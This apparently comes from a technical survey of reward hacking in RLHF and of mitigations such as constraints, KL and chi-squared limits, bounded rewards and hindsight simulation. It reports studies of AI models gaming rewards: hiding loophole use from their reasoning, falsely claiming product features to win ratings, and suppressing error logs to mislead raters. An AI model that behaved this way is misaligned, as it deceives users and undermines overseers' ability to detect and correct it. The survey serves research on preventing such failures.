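Li and colleagues prove that the last version converges to the best policy if the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, which can't represent every possible set of probabilities, they prove only that it ends up near the best policy, at a distance that depends on the network's limits and on errors in estimating the updates. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, which a developer may not know in advance.

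### A fixed weight that switches off

Pandit and colleagues avoid oscillation of the multiplier by not having one. They maximise

E[r] − w × max(0, E[c] − b)

with a fixed weight w. The penalty disappears whenever average cost is within the limit, so the policy gains nothing by being more cautious than the limit demands. This is called a *rectified* penalty.

They state that if no reward is larger than R in size and the weight is at least R/ε, the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by no more than ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly. For a policy that breaks the limit to be the best, it must gain at least as much reward as it loses in penalties, and the reward it can gain is bounded. But if rewards can run from −R to R, the most it can gain is 2R, so the weight should be at least 2R/ε. The stated figure is right if rewards run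 from 0 to R.

Either way, the guarantee needs a large weight, which is 1,000 for rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of one percentage point on a hack rate. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight in practice and report that it keeps safety high, so their results don't depend on the theorem. Human evaluators preferred their policy in about 60 per cent of comparisons with existing methods. Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so this figure doesn't show how much the rectified penalty contributed.

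### What an average can hide

All these limits apply to an average over prompts. Suppose a tenth of users ask for a summary of a long attachment, and the policy invents all of those summaries but never hacks on anything else. Its hack rate is exactly 10 per cent, which satisfies the limit in the worked example, so the multiplier doesn't change. This outcome is plausible because a single multiplier applies the same penalty to a hack on every prompt, so the policy keeps hacking wherever the reward it gains exceeds that penalty.

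Latham and Moharrami say that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses, and that it does not extend to a different mix of prompts. If requests about long attachments rose to 40 per cent of prompts after release, the same policy would have a hack rate of 40 per cent.

A developer can set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of prompt. This works if the developer already knows which kinds are vulnerable and has enough rollouts of each to measure a hack rate.

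Chittepu and colleagues mention two other responses to the weakness of simple averages. One, HC-RLHF, replaces the plain limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This matters because developers estimate the average from a sample. Ten hacks in 100 rollouts are consistent with a true rate between about 5 and 18 per cent, so a cautious developer would want the rate in the sample to be well below the limit. This guards against unlucky samples, but even a precise average can hide the invented summaries.

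The other, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many harmless responses can't offset a few very harmful ones. This requires a graded cost. If each rollout counts only as a hack or not, the hack rate determines the distribution, so a constraint on costs pooled across all prompts adds nothing to a limit on the average.

### Removing, penalising or constraining the hacked part of a reward

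The methods described so far need someone to define the cost in advance. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this cost from a policy that has already learned to hack, then compares using the estimate as a constraint with simpler uses of it.

The method first reconstructs the reward that the policy seems to have learned. A new network takes one response from the trained policy and four from the model before training, and learns to score the trained policy's response highest. In tests where the real reward model was known, its scores and the new network's had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89.

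A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, then splits the reconstructed score into a sum of contributions from many features of the text. Beigi and colleagues take a set of known hacks, typically 100 to 500, and flag the features that add to the score and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual on those examples. For a policy that had learned to write overly long responses, they flagged 22 features, which covered padding, restatement, wordy elaboration and needless caveats. The flagged features make up the hacked part of the reward, and the rest make up the clean part.

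The researchers then retrained the policy in three ways. They *removed* the hacked part by training on the clean part alone, *penalised* it by subtracting it from the clean part, or *constrained* it by maximising the clean part while an adjustable multiplier kept the hacked part under a ceiling. They suggest setting the ceiling at 10 to 20 per cent of the hacked part's original level. The table compares these methods with ordinary training under a KL penalty. The first two rows come from an experiment with a gold model, the next two from the policy that wrote at length, and the last from a policy that refused too many requests.

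| Measure | Before repair | KL penalty | Removing | Penalising | Constraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 3.52 | 3.78 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy score minus gold score | 1.86 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Rate of responses both longer and worse | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Win rate at equal length | 50.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

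Removing the hacked part achieved most of the improvement. It probably fell short of the other two because retraining starts from a policy that already hacks, and a KL term keeps the new policy close to that one. Removing the reward for padding does not specifically train the policy to stop padding, whereas a penalty does.

Penalising hacking and constraining it performed about equally well. With a constraint, the developer doesn't have to tune the penalty's weight but still has to choose the ceiling. Beigi and colleagues say the constraint also guarantees that hacking stays below the ceiling once training has converged. But the guarantee applies to the average of an estimated quantity, and it depends on convergence, which Li and colleagues found could fail.

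A fourth method used no reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues sampled several responses from the hacked policy, kept the cleanest high-scoring ones and fine-tuned the policy on those. They report that this gave about 80 per cent of the benefit with half the computation.

All four methods depend on the labelled hacks for new information about quality. If nobody has labelled a kind of hack, its features may stay in the clean part of the reward, and retraining would then reinforce that hack.

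## Limits on how far the policy moves and how much reward it can gain

A developer with no labelled hacks and no reliable detector can still limit how strongly training optimises the reward model's score. The developer can penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, or cap the reward so that a very high score earns little more than a fairly high one. Neither method requires the developer to know which weakness the policy might exploit.

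### The KL penalty and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training maximises

E[r] − β × KL

where β is the price of each unit of KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, take each response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses. The policy that maximises the expression gives each response y the probability

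π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy and Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows where the objective leads.

Suppose an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses and scores 5 points more than every other response. At β = 1, the formula multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its share of outputs to 1.5 per cent. Halving β squares the multiplier to about 22,000 and raises the share to about 69 per cent. If the developer keeps β at 0.5 but caps the exploit's lead at 3 points, the multiplier drops to about 403 and the share to about 4 per cent.

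Small changes in β or in the score can therefore determine whether an exploit stays rare or dominates the policy's outputs. The developer chooses β without knowing how much higher an undiscovered exploit will score than other responses. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, much as constrained methods adjust a multiplier. This controls how far the policy moves, but not whether it moves toward an exploit.

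### Which distance to limit

*Correlated Proxies* gives a reason to expect such limits to work, and also a reason to doubt that KL divergence is the best one. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the behaviour of a base policy, such as the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy, it proves that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

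Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio of new to old probability, without the logarithm, and subtracts 1. One way to understand the proof is to split the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. The remainder can raise the average proxy reward by no more than the square-root term, so any gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward.

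For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 2.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the base policy. It may be no better, though, and the developer has to estimate the correlation to calculate the bound.

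Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to responses that used to be very rare. In the exploit example, increasing the exploit's share of outputs from 1.5 to 69 per cent raises the KL divergence about a hundredfold, from 0.06 to 5.7, and the chi-squared divergence more than two thousandfold, from 2.1 to about 4,700.

The paper also proposes comparing two policies by the situations they reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but they can differ for a model that uses tools or holds a long conversation, because an early action affects the situations that follow.

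The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control: rewards average speed, so cars block slip roads | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions: leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
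| Insulin dosing: puts the price of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot: small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot: rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every policy did worse than its base policy. The chi-squared limit did best in all five tasks, but its lead on the chatbot task was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL limit. In the insulin task, the improvement came mainly from comparing situations, since a KL limit on situations and actions scored −48.9. In the tomato task, that KL limit scored only 6.86, so the choice of divergence mattered too. All these figures use whichever limit strength gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

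### Errors too extreme for a KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. They proved that with such errors a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no more useful than the reference policy.

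The proof makes a few extreme responses more common, though still rare. Suppose a response from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add about 10 points or more to the average. If t is 1,000, they make up 1 per cent of outputs and the KL divergence is 0.15. If t is 100,000, they make up only 0.01 per cent of outputs and the divergence is 0.002, so a developer monitoring the divergence would see almost no change even though the average score still rises by about 10 points or more.

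If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. Errors of this kind are *light-tailed*. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Independence between error and quality requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward model's errors meet that condition, but are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extreme scores would then mostly find mediocre responses the model had overrated. Kwa and colleagues think a link of this kind explains the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed, although they can't rule out heavy tails in those reward models.

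Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random text were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text and later reward models may differ.

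### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward rules out this failure because no response can earn an extreme score. But Kwa and colleagues note that a bound can introduce a different error. For example, a share-trading system with bounded rewards might be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a smooth bound called Preference as Reward. It compares the score r with the score r_ref of a response from the reference policy to the same request:

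reward = 1 / (1 + e^(r_ref − r))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the new response. A tie with the reference response gives a reward of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 points gives 0.99. The policy therefore gains much more reward by overtaking the reference response than by extending a long lead, which adds very little.

The score is also least reliable when the lead is large. Fu and colleagues found that the preference probability matched a separate judge model's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but less well above that. In one example, a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared, and a policy trained on unbounded scores wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling without comparing any prices.

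They trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared each policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unbounded score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged parameters | 60.7% |
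| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the running average rose with the policy's scores, which raised the ceiling. During a second pass through the data, the win rate held up under Preference as Reward but declined under the rescaled score and the averaged reward models.

The bound seems to delay gaming without removing the incentive for it. With the KL penalty used in these experiments (β = 0.005), the exploit in the earlier example would make up almost all outputs at the optimum even with the bounded reward, because its lead of 0.49 is still nearly a hundred times β. Fu and colleagues report little improvement in the best checkpoint of each run. The main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training, and the levelling off of the reward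 is a useful signal to do so.

The benefit of bounding the reward also depends on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues suggest that the bound helps mainly by stabilising PPO's extra network, which GRPO lacks. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any uniform reduction in their size. With GRPO on Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate under the unbounded score fell from about 68 to 52 per cent, while under Preference as Reward it fell to about 62. On Qwen3-4B, the unbounded score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84 per cent against 81 for Preference as Reward.

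### Staying where the reward model is reliable

A limit on distance from the reference policy only roughly matches where the reward model makes mistakes. The reward model's accuracy depends partly on whether its training data contained similar responses, so it may score some distant responses accurately and misjudge some nearby ones.

Dai and colleagues therefore based their limit on the reward model's training data. They also trained the reward model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses in those data. They call a token *supported* if it could plausibly come next in those responses. During reinforcement learning, their method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

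To test whether support indicates reliability, researchers paired responses from training with responses from the starting model and checked whether the reward model preferred the same response as a gold model. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens and on 58.1 per cent when they contained unsupported ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

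With this limit, the gold score rose along with the proxy score for all three sizes of reward model that Dai and colleagues tried. It kept rising at KL divergences where the gold scores of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. However, human preferences are less consistent than a gold model's.

The method also relies on the reward model scoring familiar text accurately. A fluent English summary with invented content may contain only supported tokens, and if the judges preferred such summaries, the reward model will have learned to score them higher.

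Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead measured unfamiliarity in the reward model's internal representation. They trained the reward model to compress each response into features that keep only what predicts human preferences. The starting model's responses cluster together in this feature space, and hacked responses tended to fall well outside the cluster.

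Their penalty grows with the *Mahalanobis distance* from the centre of the cloud, which accounts for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. A response 3 units from the centre has a distance of 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where it is 3. The policy can therefore change its wording freely as long as the features stay within the usual range. By contrast, a KL penalty discourages changes in wording even if they don't affect quality.

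Miao and colleagues observed the outliers in four language models and fifteen datasets, and reported that the penalty improved the trained policies further. They also used the share of outliers as a warning sign during training. But they relied on GPT-4 both to identify hacked responses and to judge the trained policies, so anything GPT-4 tends to miss could affect both results. A response that was much better than anything the starting model wrote might also be an outlier.

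Unlike a KL penalty, these two methods add information about where the score is reliable, but they don't show whether the policy read the report it summarised.

### Choosing less greedily among several samples

Best-of-n sampling can lead to gaming without any training. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per sample would be selected about 1 per cent of the time with 100 samples, but about 63 per cent of the time with 10,000. Capping the number of samples therefore limits this kind of gaming.

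*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. If the reward rises and then falls, there is a single best selection strength.

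One way to hedge against the reward model's errors is to choose among the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is a sample's reward score. When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring sample is almost always chosen. With 100 samples and λ = 1, an exploit that scores 5 points above each of the others would be chosen about 60 per cent of the time, instead of every time. Another option is to draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. Khalaf and colleagues show that this comes very close to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, at least when scores are uniformly distributed.

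HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the strength at which further selection stops raising the true reward. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of responses, hedging raised the average true reward by about 10 per cent over picking the highest score, once there were about 50 samples or more. In tests with trained reward models, they could recover the peak in true reward whenever there was one. For some reward models that were always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the score.

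HedgeTune needs new information in the form of true-reward scores for a set of responses, which might come from a stronger judge. If that judge shares the reward model's preference for confidently stated fabrications, HedgeTune will choose the wrong hedging strength.

### Hacking under a KL penalty

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested the KL penalty on four open models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, while trying to reproduce an Anthropic study of how models that learn to hack come to misbehave in other ways (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained the models on programming tasks with known loopholes, using a prompt that described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack with most of the penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In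 a wider comparison on one model, hacking appeared sooner with weaker penalties.

The penalty may also have made hacking harder to notice. With the stronger penalty, the models more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem, then gave an answer that used a loophole. In two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, one with the penalty and one without, hack rates were similar, but the model left the hack out of its reasoning considerably more often with the penalty.

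Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established this link, because they compared only a few runs. The reward also came from tests rather than a learned reward model. A KL penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, and reasoning that plans a hack is improbable under the reference policy. A plausible explanation for the link is that the policy avoids part of the penalty by keeping its reasoning ordinary and changing only the answer, which is what earns the reward. If this is right, limiting how far the policy moves could leave a detector that reads the reasoning with less evidence of hacking.

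### Why a limit slows real improvement too

The formula for the KL optimum uses only a response's score and its reference probability. Two responses to the same prompt that match on both get the same probability, even if one is excellent and the other games the reward model, so no choice of β can guarantee that the penalty suppresses only gaming.

Suppose the reference policy gives one kind of response 10 per cent of the time and another kind 1 in 10,000 times. The common kind scores 2 points more than ordinary responses, and the rare kind 5 points more. The table shows each kind's share of output at the optimum.

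| β | Common kind, leading by 2 | Rare kind, leading by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 99% |

If the common kind is a genuine improvement and the rare kind is an exploit, a β of 1 works well because it more than quadruples the share of good responses and keeps the exploit below 1 per cent. Lowering β further eventually replaces the good responses with the exploit, which resembles the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Raising β to 2 makes the penalty stronger than necessary and loses about half the good responses.

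Now suppose the common kind is a summary bluffed from the title and the rare kind is one written after reading all forty pages. With the same figures, a β of 1 gives 45 per cent bluffs and under 1 per cent careful summaries, so the developer would do better with a much weaker penalty. Capping the score lead at 3 points would hold back the careful summaries just as it held back the exploit. A limit is therefore most useful when gaming is rarer than honest improvement under the reference policy. The developer can find out whether that is true only by checking the work itself.

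## Judging advice by what happens afterwards

Checking the work can show whether an answer was correct, but the value of advice also depends on what happens to the person who follows it. Someone who asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution gains nothing from a pleasant conversation if the television they buy doesn't have it. Yet developers usually collect ratings at the end of the conversation, before the television arrives. The rater therefore has to predict the outcome, often relying mainly on the chatbot's own claims. Training on such ratings can reward the chatbot for raising expectations as well as for giving good advice.

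### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed a simpler version of this problem, in which the work is finished but the rater sees only part of it. For example, people who rate ChatGPT's answers may not see the web pages it read. In their model, the rater forms a belief about the unseen part and scores the work by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximises how good the work looks:

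apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If the policy that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, it has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. The rater therefore either overestimates it more than the best policy or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the policy does worse work to make its merits visible. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that at least one of the two cases must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater.

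They illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so the log is empty whether the agent skips an installation or hides a failed one. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure will score it at −1.2, far above the −5 for a log that shows an error. The log with the error scores better only if the rater puts that chance above 83 per cent.

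Suspicion can also cause problems. When the rater was very suspicious, training led the agent to attempt installations that were unlikely to succeed, because skipping them would have looked like hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the rater's limited view by giving the training procedure an exact description of the rater's beliefs. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests, although they attribute one of the three to luck. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors, so even unlimited ratings can't show how the two cases differ in value. Outside such tests, developers would also have to find out what raters believe.

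### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned from events that the rater can't see to events that haven't happened yet. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. It rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing the action a that a user takes after a conversation. In simplified form:

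- *foresight value* = the average of U(s, a), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation
- *hindsight value* = the average of U(s, a), with s drawn from a simulator that doesn't depend on the conversation

Here s is the state of the world, including the television's real features, and U is the user's utility. A false claim about the television changes the user's beliefs and so raises the foresight value of buying it. It can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user buys, and that value falls if the claim leads them to buy an unsuitable television.

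The training procedure has four steps:

1. A user, played by a language model, asks the chatbot for advice and decides what to do.
2. A *world model*, also a language model, simulates the result of that decision.
3. The user learns the result and judges the service. In the experiments, the judge compared the service from two chatbots.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, either through a reward model and PPO or with DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons.

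Ordinary training on AI feedback goes straight from the decision to the judgement.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the motive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. Their formal theorem covers a narrower question, which is how far ahead the rater needs to look. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, looking N steps ahead misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

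γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) × the range of possible rewards

When γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. The theorem assumes that the rater sees accurate outcomes, so it doesn't show how good the simulator has to be.

### One purchase under both schemes

In one of the paper's test conversations, a customer insists on 8K resolution and wants the lowest price. Television A costs $1,860 and has 8K. Television B costs $1,010, and the chatbot's information doesn't specify its resolution. Television C costs $1,438 and has 8K. The customer has to ask the chatbot for these details.

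A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and claimed it had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought that.

The paper's utility rule gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that fails the requirement. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The table applies the rule to both possibilities for B.

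| Purchase | Utility if B lacks 8K | Utility if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A, $1,860 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B, $1,010 | −1 | 1 |
| C, $1,438 | 1 | 0.70 |

B is a better choice than C only if the chance that it has 8K is above 87 per cent, and the chatbot had no grounds for such confidence. But at the end of the conversation, the customer who chose B believes they have found an 8K television that costs $428 less than C. A judge comparing the two conversations at that point would probably prefer the one that led to B. If the judge learned before comparing them that B lacked 8K, the preference should reverse, and training would favour recommending C.

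Claims like the one about B became common after training on immediate ratings. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B in the same simulated shop before and after such training. When the product information didn't mention a feature the customer wanted, the share of responses claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. When the information stated that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell what was true and that training had mainly changed what it claimed.

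### Results in simulation and with people

The hindsight experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario offered three options with eight features, which the chatbot could see but the user could not. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as chatbots, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user, the judge and the world model. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate test scenarios.

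Most of the training used *partial hindsight*, in which the user learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
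| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing, since no other result scores below zero. Hindsight made the advice modestly useful, though no chatbot could average 1 because some scenarios contain no suitable item. The small simulator predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but training with it still produced most of the improvement, which supports the argument that a rough simulator can be enough.

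Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when advising on restaurants and courses.

With full hindsight, which reveals everything about the outcome, ratings became aligned with utility. A conversation about dishwashers shows what partial hindsight can miss. The customer needed adjustable racks, and the chatbot knew that both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The chatbot, trained with partial hindsight, claimed that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81, and would later learn that it had adjustable racks. The customer would not learn that the cheaper model had them too, so the false claim would not lower the rating.

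The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
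| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either version. The result is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality, at least in a shop where each purchase clearly passes or fails. But participants were given a requirement instead of shopping for themselves, and they picked questions from a menu, with answers that were written in advance.

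In another test, a majority of 30 people agreed with the AI judge in each of ten scenarios about which of two shops gave better service. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the result is consistent with a true rate of majority agreement as low as about 70 per cent.

Training only on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, accuracy on question answering was 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings and 58 per cent after training with hindsight. On summaries, the figures were 58, 51 and 60 per cent. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore came from the drop in accuracy after training on immediate ratings. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, hindsight produced a clearer gain, from 44 to 50 per cent, while immediate ratings left accuracy at 43. The hindsight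 version also did better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods.

These chatbots are small models released in 2023 and 2024. The *Machine Bullshit* experiment reused the models trained on immediate ratings, so it helps explain the original result but doesn't independently repeat it.

### Ways to game a simulated outcome

The world model's prompt has to leave out the conversation. If the prompt included the chatbot's claim that television B had 8K, the world model might simulate a delighted customer watching an 8K picture. The judge still reads the conversation, though, so a charming manner could still earn some reward.

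The separation prevents the chatbot from changing the simulator's errors, but the chatbot can still steer users towards choices that the simulator overrates. Suppose the simulator predicts that buyers of an expensive brand are always satisfied, when only half of them are. The chatbot could raise its reward by recommending that brand, without making any false claims about its features. The simulator is then another imperfect proxy, and training can overoptimise it, as Gao and colleagues observed with reward models.

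Some tasks don't allow the separation at all. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose AI experiments. Running every experiment would be too expensive, so the reward is based on a world model that reads each proposal and predicts how much it would improve results. The world model learns from records of real experiments, but because it has to read the proposal, a persuasive one might earn a better prediction. The method also adds predicted results to the pool of past results that the proposer sees during training, so an error in a prediction could carry forward.

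A separate doubt is whether a simulated customer who has been misled behaves as a misled person would. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested whether language models could play students with a particular misconception. After receiving feedback, the simulated students tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem from scratch, even if the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated customer might likewise recover from a misleading answer more easily than a person would, so training would underestimate the harm. In the shopping study, the simulated customers' decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time, but those decisions were much simpler than most that people seek advice about.

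### Training on real outcomes

A developer could avoid simulators by waiting to see what happens. Forecasting is the easiest case, because a model's prediction rarely affects the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training environment in which a model searches for information and gives a probability for an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. On a scheduled date, the environment looks up the result and assigns the reward.

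A suitable scoring rule also discourages false confidence. The Brier score, for instance, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 60 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60 per cent and 0.40 for a forecast of 100 per cent.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on resolved events substantially improved accuracy and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur). *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that its model outperformed the leading reasoning models of the time on both, even though the outcomes used for training were noisy, delayed and sparse.

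Advice is harder to assess because its results depend on luck and on whether the user follows it. If good advice leads to a good outcome 60 per cent of the time and poor advice 50 per cent, a developer would need nearly 400 users in each group to tell the two apart reliably. The developer also sees only the outcome of the option the user chose.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) removes some of the luck by training in a simulated business. The training restores the business to a given morning and runs four continuations with the same future random events, so differences in profit reflect the agent's decisions. This also applies Holmström's point that information about luck can be as valuable as information about effort.

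Judging advice this way is still difficult when successes are rare. With its original instructions, the stronger of two models beat a reference run 8.3 per cent of the time. If each of the four continuations had that chance independently, all four would fail 71 per cent of the time, and a reward that recorded only success or failure would then show no difference between them for training to use. More detailed instructions raised the success rate to 37.5 per cent, which on the same assumption would reduce the chance of all four failing to 15 per cent.

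Personal advice may give an even weaker signal. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and two weeks later. The effects of good and bad advice might have cancelled out in the average, but a reward based on well-being two weeks later could still easily be mostly noise.

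Sometimes the advice may not change behaviour at all. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not detectably differ between the groups. A reward based on immediate ratings would still have favoured the chatbots.

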